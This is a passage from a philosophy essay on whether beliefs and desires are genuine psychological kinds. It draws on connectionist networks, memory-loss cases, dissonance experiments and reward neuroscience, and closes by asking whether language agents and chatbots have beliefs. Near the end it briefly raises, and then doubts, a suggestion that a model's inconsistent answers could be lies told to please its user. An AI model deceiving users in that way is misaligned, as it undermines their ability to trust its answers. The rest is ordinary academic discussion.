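Her second point is stronger. Folk psychology describes beliefs as discrete causes at its own level, but she denies that a lower-level theory has to find discrete structures to match. Her example is the gene that geneticists say causes sickle-cell anaemia. She thinks the complicated structure that realises this gene is unlikely to matter to biochemists as such. The example is a poor one, because biologists had already traced the disease to a single change in a single gene, which is a highly discrete cause. But her principle does not depend on this example, and the record groove illustrates the principle just as well.

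Egan holds that people treat beliefs as causes without taking any view of how the mind is built, a position she calls *minimalism*. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by about six or seven, and she knows of no evidence that they have views about cognitive architecture at that age. Folk psychology could still be false of someone. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martians move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. However well we can predict the robot's behaviour, it has no beliefs, because the causes of that behaviour lie outside it. Nothing that connectionists hope to discover would show that people's behaviour is caused from outside in this way.

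If she is right, a commonsense functionalist can accept everything Ramsey and colleagues say about how Network A stores information and still hold that a person with such a memory has beliefs. But her evidence for what people think is thin. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) complains that everyone in this debate, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people think without collecting evidence. Minimalism would not reassure a psychofunctionalist in any case, because the best psychological theory might turn out to be connectionist.

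### Do networks that share a content have anything else in common?

The replies about hidden parts or patterns of activation don't answer the second argument. Even if a critic found the exact state in Network A that stores "Dogs have fur", connectionists could still have nothing general to say about the networks that store that proposition.

Egan's point about levels applies here, and it is stronger than it was against the first argument. A grouping that looks arbitrary in one theory's terms can be useful in another's. In Pettit's account of program explanation, for example, a shared property can explain an effect that different lower-level states produce. Ramsey and colleagues tried to block this reply in advance by restricting their argument to networks offered as *psychological* models, in competition with semantic networks, and not as accounts of how a brain carries out the processes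 that psychologists describe. But a psychological theory need not be the only one, and the restriction does not rule out useful generalisations at a higher level.

They may also have overestimated how different the networks are. Swapping two of Network A's hidden units, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. The four hidden units can be put in 24 orders, so at least 24 lists of weights produce the same behavior. Comparing the weights one by one would make these networks look unrelated.

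A better test would use the combinations in the table that the networks were not taught. We could train a hundred networks on the same sixteen propositions, from different random weights, and look at their outputs for "Cats have legs" and the other four. If nearly all the networks agreed, we could predict something new about a network from what it had stored, whatever its weights were, so the description of what it had stored would be projectible. If they disagreed, Ramsey and colleagues' second argument would be much stronger. Ramsey and colleagues mention these outputs only for Network A, and only to show that it can generalise.

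Even then, the argument would concern only content types. All these networks store propositions by the same method and were trained by the same procedure, and a connectionist can say a good deal about them as a group. So the attitude kind, believing as such, might be a good kind even if believing that dogs have fur is not.

Egan discusses a related problem, raised by Martin Davies, that arises within one person. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor infers that Oscar is unmarried, and draws the same inference about Elmer. Davies thinks common sense attributes both inferences to her grasp of the concept of a bachelor, and that this requires a single inner state to be at work each time. Distributed networks tend not to have such a state. In an example of Smolensky's, the pattern for coffee in a cup has only a family resemblance to the pattern for coffee in a jar. Davies concludes that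 a creature with a brain like this would not have beliefs.

Egan answers that common sense includes no view about how anyone's grasp of a concept works. A family resemblance between the two coffee patterns may also be enough for them to belong to one type, as they could on Nanay's picture of types as regions. Davies's argument would then fail unless he could show that the patterns are too far apart to share a type.

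### From small networks to human heads

Ramsey and colleagues call their networks "tiny toys" and do not defend them as models of human memory. Critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks could grow from sixteen propositions to the hundreds of thousands that a person remembers. That doubt is much less plausible now that very large trained networks can answer questions on almost any subject. A stronger criticism is that teaching a new proposition to a network like A takes extensive retraining, whereas Henry can remember that the keys are in the refrigerator after being told once. Ramsey and colleagues answer that their conditional claim is still true if human memory is different, because they said only what would follow if it were like their networks. This is correct, but if human memory is different, we can't use the conditional to determine whether anyone has beliefs.

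The networks do show that a system can answer correctly without storing each proposition separately. Before connectionism, almost every model of memory for facts stored each proposition in its own place. Network A gives sixteen correct answers without doing so. Anna's ability to answer dozens of questions about her flat therefore does not by itself show that her brain has a separate state for each answer.

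The claim that her brain works as the network does goes further. In his 1994 review, Stich separates two claims about a trained network. The modest claim is that the finished network does a task in roughly the way people do it, at some level of abstraction. The bolder claim is that the training also resembles the way people learn. He thinks back propagation is unrealistic both as psychology and as neurology, so the bolder claim looks implausible. The modest claim needs more support than the network's success at the task. Stich cites work by McLaughlin and Warfield, who found that older symbol-based programs recognise patterns about as accurately as connectionist networks and learn to do so much faster. If both sorts of program can do a task, we can't tell which sort people resemble just from the fact that people can do it too.

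The networks are also too simple to have beliefs, however they store information. Network A has no desires, and its only output is a number. It therefore has no state that combines with a desire to lead to action, as platitude (c) requires, and it would still lack one if each of its sixteen propositions had a separate node. So the argument has to be about a creature that has desires and acts, and whose memory is distributed in the same way. No network in the paper models such a creature.

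The false-memory experiment described earlier provides evidence about real brains. Researchers made mice fear one harmless box, but not another, by reactivating the cells that had been active when the mice were in the first box. At least some memory traces in a mouse's brain are therefore separate enough for an experimenter to manipulate one without manipulating all the others. This is more separation than Ramsey and colleagues found in Network A, although a memory of a box is very different from the belief that the village hotel is closed.

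## Experiments on whether belief and desire are single kinds

Even if each of Anna's beliefs is a separate state in her brain, beliefs may have too little in common for psychologists to study them as one kind. The same could be true of desires. Psychologists have done experiments that bear on this, but one of the best-known arguments starts with the case of an old woman who is losing her memory.

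### Mrs T and President McKinley

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of his 1983 book, Stich describes Mrs T, whom his family employed when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. She began to lose her memory in her seventies, and eventually forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated when asked what had happened to him. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

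Stich informally asked people whether Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all of them said no. (He doesn't say how many people he asked.) He uses their answer against theories that sort beliefs by their *potential* causes and effects. Suppose that her illness erased most of her memories but left the rest unchanged. If someone could restore her belief that assassinated people are dead, she would combine it with what was left and conclude that McKinley was dead, just as a healthy person would. Her state would therefore have the same effects as the healthy person's belief in a mind with its other beliefs intact, so these theories count the two as the same belief and imply that she never lost it.

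Stich's eight-year-old son could say that E = mc². Stich doubts that the boy believed what a physicist believes, although the boy's state might not have to change for him to believe it later, once he had learned a lot of physics. Stich also imagines future scientists whose views about hydrogen are very different from ours, and asks whether they share our belief that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. He finds that most people without philosophical training want to answer "yes and no". He also says that rewording a question about what a person believes can often produce conflicting answers.

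All of this concerns content types. It suggests that there may be no firm answer to whether two people, or one person at two times, believe the same thing. It does not show that Mrs T had no beliefs, since she presumably believed that someone was talking to her. Stich's example of an imaginary man called Paul comes closer to addressing the attitude kind. Paul has a single sentence of the future scientists' theory in his head and none of the rest, and Stich says that in everyday terms this isolated state hardly counts as a belief.

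A functionalist can agree with him about both of them. People tend to draw conclusions from what they believe, and Mrs T no longer drew any from what she said about McKinley. Functionalists who ask what her state did in the mind she actually had will therefore say, as Stich's informants did, that she had stopped believing what she said. Her case is a problem only for functionalists who ask what the state would do if she had all her other memories back.

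### The search for laws of belief

Psychologists might find laws that hold for beliefs whatever their content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think psychologists already have. Both are psychofunctionalists who take a belief to be a relation to a mental representation. They admit that earlier psychofunctionalists had only one law to offer, roughly platitude (c), that people do what they think will get them what they want. In their view, this was because those philosophers knew cognitive psychology well but paid little attention to social psychology, where researchers had been studying how people acquire and change beliefs.

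One proposed law is that people acquire beliefs automatically. The best-known evidence comes from *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993). Participants read reports of two robberies as the text moved across a screen. They knew that sentences in black were true and those in red were false. The false sentences made the crime sound worse in one report and less serious in the other. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit while the false sentences went by. Afterwards everyone recommended prison terms for the robbers.

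| | False sentences made the crime sound worse | False sentences made it sound less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Undistracted readers | 7.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Distracted readers | 11.2 years | 5.8 years |

Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that people believe a sentence as soon as they understand it, and need time and attention to reject it.

The sentences in red clearly influenced the distracted readers. But those readers may have failed to register, or forgotten, which sentences were red. Someone who remembers a sentence from a mostly true report, but not its colour, has good reason to guess that it was true. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, also found that the effect depends on what a sentence says. For example, it is informative to learn that someone does *not* own a television, but not that he does *not* walk barefoot to work. Distraction made people more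 likely to misremember false sentences as true only when their falsity was uninformative.

The law is supposed to hold for believing as such, so this is evidence about the attitude kind. If people accept some sorts of sentence automatically and not others, the law is narrower than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need it to be. The experiment provides little evidence about tokens, because we cannot infer from an average of 11.2 years whether any particular distracted reader had come to believe a false sentence.

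### Storing beliefs in separate places

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that the mind stores beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict one another because the mind rarely uses them together. Their example comes from Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

Their evidence for contradictory beliefs includes *Knowledge Partitioning* (2000), in which Lewandowsky and Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how fires would spread. Fire tends to spread uphill, but wind can push it downhill. In the crucial cases, a light wind was blowing down the slope. When the experimenters described the fire as one that had to be controlled, the commanders expected it to spread downhill with the wind. They expected the same fire to spread uphill against the wind when told it was a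 back burn, which firefighters light to use up the fuel in another fire's path.

Since the same people made both predictions, this result is closer to being about tokens. Each commander may have had two incompatible beliefs about fire and used one at a time, or may have had a single, badly designed rule that mentioned back burns. Either would have led to the same answers, so we can't tell from the predictions alone how many states produced them.

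An eliminativist could use the same result. Jenson thinks psychologists need a notion of belief on which one state guides both what a person says and what she does, and on which her beliefs are largely consistent. He argues that if nothing in people's heads meets both conditions, cognitive scientists should stop talking about beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drop both conditions and still hold that people have beliefs.

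They also suggest a way to find out which beliefs a particular person has stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets can work out that there are fewer than 127, but has probably never stored that fact. Working something out usually takes longer than remembering it, so she should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127. This would be evidence about tokens, although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum warn that reaction times also depend on other things. (People can take a long time to remember an old password.)

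### Changing one's mind for a dollar

Their main example of a law of change comes from *cognitive dissonance* theory. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when they meet evidence against something they believe, and relieve it in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the most rational.

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith gave students an hour of tedious work, including turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then asked some of the students to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. Of the 60 students whose answers they analysed, 20 received $1 for the lie, 20 received $20, and 20 told no lie. All of them later rated how enjoyable the work had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group, and −0.45 among those who had not lied.

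The larger reward didn't make the task seem better, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain why. A student who lied for $20 had an obvious excuse, since that was a lot of money in 1959, but one who lied for $1 had no such excuse, and the lie conflicted with his belief that he was a good person. He could remove the conflict by deciding that the task had been fun after all, because then he had not lied.

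This is the sort of surprising generalisation that could show belief to be a useful kind, but it has two weaknesses. First, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dissonance usually arises from conflicts with the beliefs that one is good, that one is clever, and that one is consistent, so the law would depend heavily on the content of beliefs. Second, the law seems to hold for more than beliefs. They cite experiments in which people rank some items, choose between two they ranked about equally, and then rank everything again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down. These rankings show what someone likes or wants, so a law that covers them does not separate belief from desire.

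Chen and Risen describe another problem with the ranking experiments in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose Anna ranks two posters sixth and seventh, but has always liked the seventh slightly better. She will probably choose it, and may well rank it higher the second time. Chosen items can therefore rise on average even if nobody's preferences change.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat another standard result in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more than people who feel they have no choice, but the researchers did not find this difference. Writing the essays did seem to affect attitudes, so people may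 persuade themselves by writing, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives.

The evidence for a single attitude kind is therefore weaker than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest, but none of this shows that belief has no laws. Their case does not depend on finding a neural kind, because they agree that attempts to match beliefs with brain areas or kinds of neural state have failed.

### Attributed beliefs and inner states

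The states that obey psychologists' laws may not be the beliefs that people attribute to one another. *How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) argues that each can occur without the other. Curry calls this a *double dissociation*, a term neuropsychologists use when one patient has lost one ability but kept another, and a second patient shows the reverse. His dissociations are philosophical examples rather than laboratory results.

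Three people in a café all believe that there is hot coffee in a mug. Mo, the barista, knows it is a French roast made from Guatemalan beans and that she poured it at 196°F. Delia, who is thinking about work, knows only that it is a dark roast and hot enough to warn her son about. Her son Roger is three, uses "mug" for any drinking vessel, and has only a rough idea of heat. Mo might feel proud of the temperature. Roger might conclude that every cup and glass in the room is full of scary hot coffee. The same words describe what all three believe, but their inner states differ in what they represent and what they lead to.

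Curry thinks the same inner states can also go with different beliefs. In an example he adapts from Dennett, a woman feels no joy and says she wants to die. Brown usually takes people at their word, so he concludes that she believes she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, and thinks she is confused about what she believes. Both men know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel, and they predict her behaviour equally well. Curry says that she has the belief from Brown's point of view but not from Jones's. He compares the case to the photograph of a dress that looked white and gold to about 60% of people and blue and black to about 30%.

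The café example is a good argument against treating a content type as a single sort of inner state. The other example will persuade only those who already think that beliefs depend on interpreters. Anyone else can say that Jones has a bad theory, or that the two men agree about the woman and disagree about the word "believes". Curry answers that colours depend on how people actually see, even though human colour vision is imperfect too. But this assumes that beliefs depend on interpreters as colours depend on perceivers.

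Neither example counts against the token reading's idea of a belief, because some state of Delia's led her to warn Roger, whatever was going on in Mo. Another of Curry's examples does concern tokens. He believes that he can help himself to a certain brand of coffee from a university lounge on weekday mornings. To believe this he needs representations of the brand, of weekdays, of permission and of the way to the lounge, and he doubts that these form a single unit in his mind. If he is right, what we call one belief may depend on several inner states. A commonsense functionalist can accept this if the states together fill the belief role.

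### Wanting without liking

Philosophers in this debate have paid less attention to desire than to belief, but the experimental evidence that desire is not a single kind is clearer. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that pursuing a thing and enjoying it depend on partly different systems in the brain. It is easy to attribute both to one state because people usually enjoy getting what they want. Berridge calls the pursuit "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking", with quotation marks because he doesn't mean exactly what people ordinarily mean by the words.

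Rats show what they like by how they react to tastes, licking their lips at something sweet and gaping at something bitter. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in reward-related parts of rats' brains. Rats in this condition don't seek out food, and will starve next to it unless someone feeds them. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats reacted as normal rats do, so they still "liked" the sugar although they had stopped "wanting" it.

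Peciña and colleagues (2003) found the opposite pattern in mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice were keener than normal mice to reach a sweet reward ("wanting") but showed no more sign of enjoying the taste ("liking").

These results concern the attitude kind. If the desire role includes both pursuing a thing and enjoying it, none of these systems fills the whole role. Lewis could accept this, because a state can deserve the name "desire" without satisfying every platitude. He could identify desire with the state that leads to action and say that it usually goes with enjoyment.

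Berridge's "wanting" also differs somewhat from that state. It is a pull that the sight or smell of a reward can trigger, and it may draw an animal towards something without any belief about how to get it. He distinguishes it from ordinary desires for a goal, such as Anna's wish to know who is knocking. So the word "desire" may cover two kinds of motivation as well as a kind of enjoyment. This suggests that what psychologists learn about a rat's craving for sugar may not apply to Anna's wish, but not that she lacked the wish.

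Some theorists would merge desire with belief instead. On predictive theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors, either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. A thirsty man might reach for a glass because his brain predicts that he will be drinking. On this account there is only one basic kind of state, prediction, rather than the two in everyday psychology.

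Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain*, object to losing the distinction. They accept that the theories might unify much of cognitive science, but argue that they leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. Their article is a commentary and reports no new experiment.

The threat to functionalism seems small in any case. If the man finds the glass empty, his prediction that it contains water should change, but his "prediction" that he will drink should persist and send him to the tap. The first plays the role of a belief and the second the role of a desire, even if the brain uses predictions for both. A predictive theory would eliminate these two kinds of attitude only if it showed that no such difference exists.

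### Who believes that JFK went to Harvard?

Posłajko's view that beliefs exist but are not real depends partly on how little people who share a belief have in common. Horowitz reports that Posłajko imagines two people who believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard: an academic who studies American presidents, and a distracted student who has no interest in politicians but happens to remember this fact. They would say and do different things, and their underlying cognitive states are probably very different too. Something about each makes it true that he has the belief, but Posłajko sees no reason to think it is the same sort of thing in both.

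This argument concerns a content type and doesn't deny that either person has their beliefs. Posłajko also makes a claim about the attitude kind. In a passage Zawidzki quotes in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Posłajko says that psychologists have no agreed criteria for detecting beliefs and may be using one label for several different mechanisms.

Horowitz answers the example with a dilemma. If a fuller description would show that the academic and the student believe slightly different things, the example doesn't test whether people with the same belief are alike. If they believe exactly the same thing, Horowitz says, they behave differently only because their other beliefs and desires differ. If everything else in their minds were the same, the belief would affect their behavior in the same way. The states responsible are then probably similar in function and structure,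 even if they are made of different stuff. He adds that if such similarities aren't real, neither are the properties that biologists study.

Horowitz's reply works, but the real similarity it finds between states may not be the one people track when they say who believes what. To find what the two beliefs have in common, he asks what each would do alongside the same other beliefs. Stich aimed his story about Mrs T at this test. By that standard, her state was still the belief that McKinley was assassinated, although almost nobody would say she believed it.

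Posłajko objects that if we divide contents finely enough, no two people will ever believe the same thing. He gives the example of his own belief that Birmingham is north of Oxford. He held it before he had been to either city, then visited both, and his memories of England are now fading. A theorist who draws fine enough distinctions could say that the content of his belief changed each time. He also thinks it is circular to define beliefs by what they cause and then claim that beliefs are causes.

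The charge of circularity doesn't settle much, because functionalists openly define beliefs by what they do. We can still ask whether states that fit the definition have anything else in common. In his reply in *Studia Semiotyczne*, Posłajko compares two functional categories, valves and predators. Valves in general have nothing interesting in common beyond the definition, whereas predators share many features besides hunting other animals. He thinks believers are more like valves, but says that evidence could change his mind.

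Dissonance would be such evidence if it held up, because nobody would guess from the definition of belief that a smaller bribe changes more minds. But since it would be a fact about believing in general, it would support the claim that the attitude of belief is a single kind, without showing what the academic and the student have in common.

### Two other ways to be a kind

The philosopher Richard Boyd held that the members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps the cluster together. Posłajko doubts that cognitive scientists will find such a mechanism for belief inside the head. Zawidzki replies that this is the wrong place to look, because the mechanism could be outside the head.

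We can predict a chess program's moves without knowing how it computes them, by assuming that it wants to win and will choose sensible moves. This works because programmers designed it to play well. Dennett thinks we can predict animals and people in a similar way because natural selection tends to produce creatures that act sensibly.

Zawidzki takes the other candidate from the philosopher Robert Brandom. When someone sincerely says that the shop is shut, others hold her to it. They expect her to accept what follows from it and may criticise her if she then sets off there to buy milk. On this account, to believe something is to have taken on a commitment of this kind. Zawidzki argues that any population that uses language to coordinate will need such commitments and will hold people to them.

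Both proposals would explain why it is useful to attribute beliefs to people even if believers have nothing interesting in common inside their heads. Zawidzki mentions detectives, who can often trap a suspect by working out what he does and doesn't know. He compares belief with money, which economists can use to make good predictions even though coins, notes and bank balances are physically very different.

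He admits that both accounts depart from the everyday idea of belief. Natural selection doesn't always produce good designs, and people readily attribute irrational beliefs to one another. Brandom's account also seems to fit Anna poorly, since she told nobody what she thought about the knock and had gone to the door before anyone could hold her to it. Posłajko replies that the social role of a believer is too thin to predict much. The example of the detective suggests otherwise, although the detective also has to know what the suspect wants.

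### Does it matter whether belief is a kind?

Witold Hensel, another contributor to the Studia Semiotyczne issue, doubts that this is the right way to find out whether beliefs are real. Suppose "belief" refers through a causal link, a possibility Stich left open. If psychologists then show that beliefs are not separate states, or are not consistent, a realist can reply that beliefs are real but we were mistaken about them. Hensel thinks realists have given this reply so often that it is no longer clear what they are defending.

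He gives the example of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who call themselves realists about belief but accept laws that conflict with everyday psychology. Churchland predicted that science would move beyond everyday psychology, and he never denied that brains represent the world, so he could accept a good deal of their theory without giving up his eliminativism. Hensel recommends going back to asking whether the theory that contains "belief" is roughly true, which is close to how Lewis and Churchland originally set up the dispute.

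Hensel also thinks current standards for natural kinds are too weak to establish that a kind is real. Philosophers used to require sharp boundaries and a hidden essence, but not even water and tigers clearly pass that test. Many now require only that a category support successful predictions, which a category grouped together for convenience might do. Hensel's example is the choleric personality, from the theory that four bodily fluids govern health and character. He suggests that it may support more predictions than argon does, since argon hardly reacts with anything.

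The example is less damaging than it looks, because a category is projectible only if predictions based on it really tend to come true, and doctors may only have thought that their predictions about choleric people did. Hensel's general point still holds. Even if experiments showed that "belief" is useful for prediction, it could mark either a division in nature or a convenient grouping. It would be more informative if experiments showed that "belief" is not useful for prediction, since Hensel accepts that realists are in trouble if belief fails even a weak test.

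In *Against imagination*, Nanay says we should never have expected an everyday word to mark such a division. People understand each other well when they talk about lilies, but biologists don't recognise a group that matches the everyday word "lily". Nanay calls beliefs and desires "the lilies of the mind". He uses the comparison mainly to prepare for a similar argument about imagination, and relies on Stich and others for the case against belief.

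Nanay thinks psychologists have found a better category than belief or desire in *representation*, which includes both but also much of what goes on in perception. He does not conclude that psychologists should talk only about neurons, just as biologists who gave up on "lily" found better groupings of plants instead of describing every plant cell by cell. He also warns against making too much of variety within a category, since mammals vary enormously and "mammal" is still a good biological kind.

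"Representation" may be too broad to replace "belief", though. A state in the visual cortex can represent an edge, but it doesn't make anyone uncomfortable about having lied for a dollar. To explain results like Festinger and Carlsmith's, psychologists would need a narrower category, which might closely resemble belief. If it didn't, "belief", like "lily", would not name a single kind, and the state that sent Anna to the door would need a new name.

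## Arguments about beliefs and goals in artificial systems

In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated village, Smallville, and populated it with *language agents*. A language agent combines a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) with a program that lets the model observe, remember and plan. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on most theories of belief and desire.

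Each agent starts with a written backstory that describes its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the village, the program records what the agent observes, in English sentences, in a file called the memory stream. The language model scores these memories for importance, selects those relevant to the current situation, and draws general conclusions from them. It also writes a plan for each day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. One agent, which we can call the host, had a backstory that gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The host met every resident of Smallville, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

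Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for the host's believing that p is having a sentence that means p in its memory stream. The best candidate for its desiring that p is having the sentence "You desire that p" there. Suppose the program writes "Someone is knocking at the door" in the stream, and the host goes to see who it is, as Anna did.

### One agent, two readings

If psychologists conclude that believing is not a genuine kind of state, there is no scientific answer to whether the host, or Anna, believes that someone is knocking. Researchers could still find out what the sentence in the host's file did by running the same evening many times, with and without the sentence, and counting how often the host went to the door. Nobody can do this with Anna. To predict what other agents would do, researchers would need some category other than belief.

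On the token reading, characters in a simulated village might have beliefs even if people have none. If beliefs must be functionally discrete, as Ramsey and colleagues claim, and human memory works like their Network A, then Anna has no beliefs. But the host's sentences are functionally discrete. A programmer can delete the one about the knock without changing the others, and can check whether the program retrieved it before the host made its plan.

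Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that beliefs must be discrete. The host's information isn't all stored as separate sentences, either. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where such a system can hold information: the language model's weights, the text it is currently processing, and external files. If the host gets the decorations ready for 14 February, although no sentence in its file gives the date of Valentine's Day, the date came from the weights. Like Network A, the model does not have a separate weight for each fact.

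The file also can't be used to answer every question about causes. Suppose the program retrieves the sentence about the knock and another about keys left in the lock, and both go into the language model together. If either alone would have sent the host to the door, the file does not show which one did, so Stich's problem about Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs arises again within the language model.

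### Who fixes the role

The host can have beliefs that people lack only if something other than human psychology fixes the belief role. Commonsense functionalists can allow this, because the everyday platitudes about belief could be false of people and true of something else. Psychofunctionalists would find it much harder to allow, because they take the belief role from the best theory of human cognition. If that theory has no state close enough to belief, people have no beliefs and there is no belief role for the host to fill.

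Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief, and their verdicts on language agents differ accordingly:

| What a belief is | Does the host have beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Whatever fits the everyday platitudes (Lewis) | Yes |
| An inner state that meets Fodor's conditions | Yes |
| A pattern of dispositions to act and reason | Yes, and some much simpler systems do too |
| A pattern of dispositions that includes conscious experiences (Schwitzgebel) | Only as a borderline case, if it has no experiences |
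| Whatever has the role that belief has in human psychology | Perhaps not |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first conclude that the agents have beliefs and desires. They think Lewis's method implies this more or less directly, because the designers built the agents' sentences to work as the platitudes describe. The host does roughly fit the platitudes, which the designers' intentions alone would not guarantee. The knock leads to a sentence, as (a) requires. The model draws conclusions from that sentence and others, as (b) requires, and these conclusions shape what the host does, as (c) requires.

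The host's desires are more puzzling, because they are stored in the same file as its beliefs and differ from them only in wording. Someone can read in her old diary that she wants to learn Greek and feel no inclination to do so. Similarly, "You desire that the party goes well" might express only a belief about what the host desires. A functionalist would judge the sentence by its effects rather than its grammar. The goal in the backstory led the host to spend a day inviting people, so it had at least some of the effects of a desire.

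Fodor's conditions are that the states can be true or false (or at least have content that the world can match), that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of commonsense psychology are largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini joke that the agents' language of thought is English. But a note on Anna's fridge that says "We are out of milk" can be false and can send Ben to the shop, so it meets the first two conditions, and only the third rules it out as a belief. Like the host's file, the note does nothing until it is read. So if anything in Smallville believes that someone is knocking, it is the whole system of model, program and file. Lin gives an example of how much the rest of the system can matter. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

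On Lewis's later version of functionalism, whether the host has beliefs depends on which population it belongs to. If it counts as a member of the human population, it is an abnormal member that lacks whatever state occupies the belief role in humans. Lewis would more likely treat it as he treated Martians, and ask which state occupies the role in agents of its own sort. A faulty copy of the host whose sentences never affected its plans would then have beliefs on Lewis's version but not on the token reading, like Ben in the crowd of a hundred.

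Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that a psychofunctionalist may not attribute beliefs to language agents, because their internal workings are so unlike those of people. They note that some philosophers call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic and regard such results as a serious objection to it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly doubts that words like "belief" are so closely tied to the human case. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply to a system depends fairly little on how it works inside, and contrasts them with "deep" concepts, for which this matters more. If he is right, psychofunctionalists have misunderstood what kind of concept belief is.

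Even a psychofunctionalist has to decide how much of human psychology to include. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the Specificity Problem. If the discomfort of cognitive dissonance is part of what belief is, the host probably has no beliefs, but if it only usually accompanies belief in people, the host's lack of it is irrelevant. Experiments on people can't easily settle the question, because in people the discomfort and belief occur together.

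### Chatbots and coding agents

The host is an easy case, because its designers gave it a file full of sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask the harder question of whether language models like the one behind ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for inner states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act, both of which nearly every theory of these attitudes requires. They think researchers who examine and alter the models' internal activity have made a strong case that the models have such inner states, but they regard the dispositions as an open question.

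One objection, from the philosopher Grace Helton, concerns belief in particular. She argues that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to corrections and examples within a conversation. They conclude that Helton's argument allows for beliefs in the model's temporary activity, even if nothing stored in its weights is a belief. The argument has even less force against the host, whose file changes whenever it observes something new.

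The evidence for desires and intentions comes mainly from coding agents. These systems divide a large task into smaller ones, write code across many files, test it, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes something about the state of the code, wants to meet the user's specification, and intends to carry out its plan.

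Goldstein and Levinstein also raise doubts because users set the agents' goals and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. A functionalist need not worry much about either point. Platitude (c) does not require a desire to have a particular source, and Anna may well come to want to know who is there because Ben asks her to look. The belief role does not require a belief to last, either, and Anna's belief about the knock was gone within a minute.

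A more serious problem is that an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its fine-tuning and instructions from both the operator and the user, which need not form a single ordered set of goals. A slight change in the wording of a request can also produce very different behaviour. This sensitivity matters for the token reading, because a state that leads to sensible action under one wording but not another lacks part of a belief's functional role.

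Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. This would preserve the attitude tokens but weaken the kind, since what researchers learned about one conversation might tell them little about the next. Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers may be lies. That reply needs independent support, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. More modestly, Chalmers compares a model whose answers vary with the prompt to people who, in Schwitzgebel's phrase, are in between believing and not believing. He points out that models answer many other questions consistently.

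### New names for beliefs and desires

Chalmers would like researchers to be able to keep a running log of what an AI system thinks and wants. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

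He accepts that belief and desire may be crude categories, as Churchland argued, and that people will go on disagreeing about whether AI systems have minds. So he proposes to speak of *generalized propositional attitudes*, which need not belong to a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. The proposal also covers states that represent the world as a map does, without sentence-like structure.

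This replaces the type but keeps the tokens. The state that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the host's belief becomes part of the host's model of the world, but it still represents that someone is knocking and still helps send the host to the door. If psychologists gave up the kind *belief*, Chalmers could agree with them without changing anything. He could even accept that no particular state is a belief, because a state that doesn't fill the belief role may still fill the less demanding role of a model.

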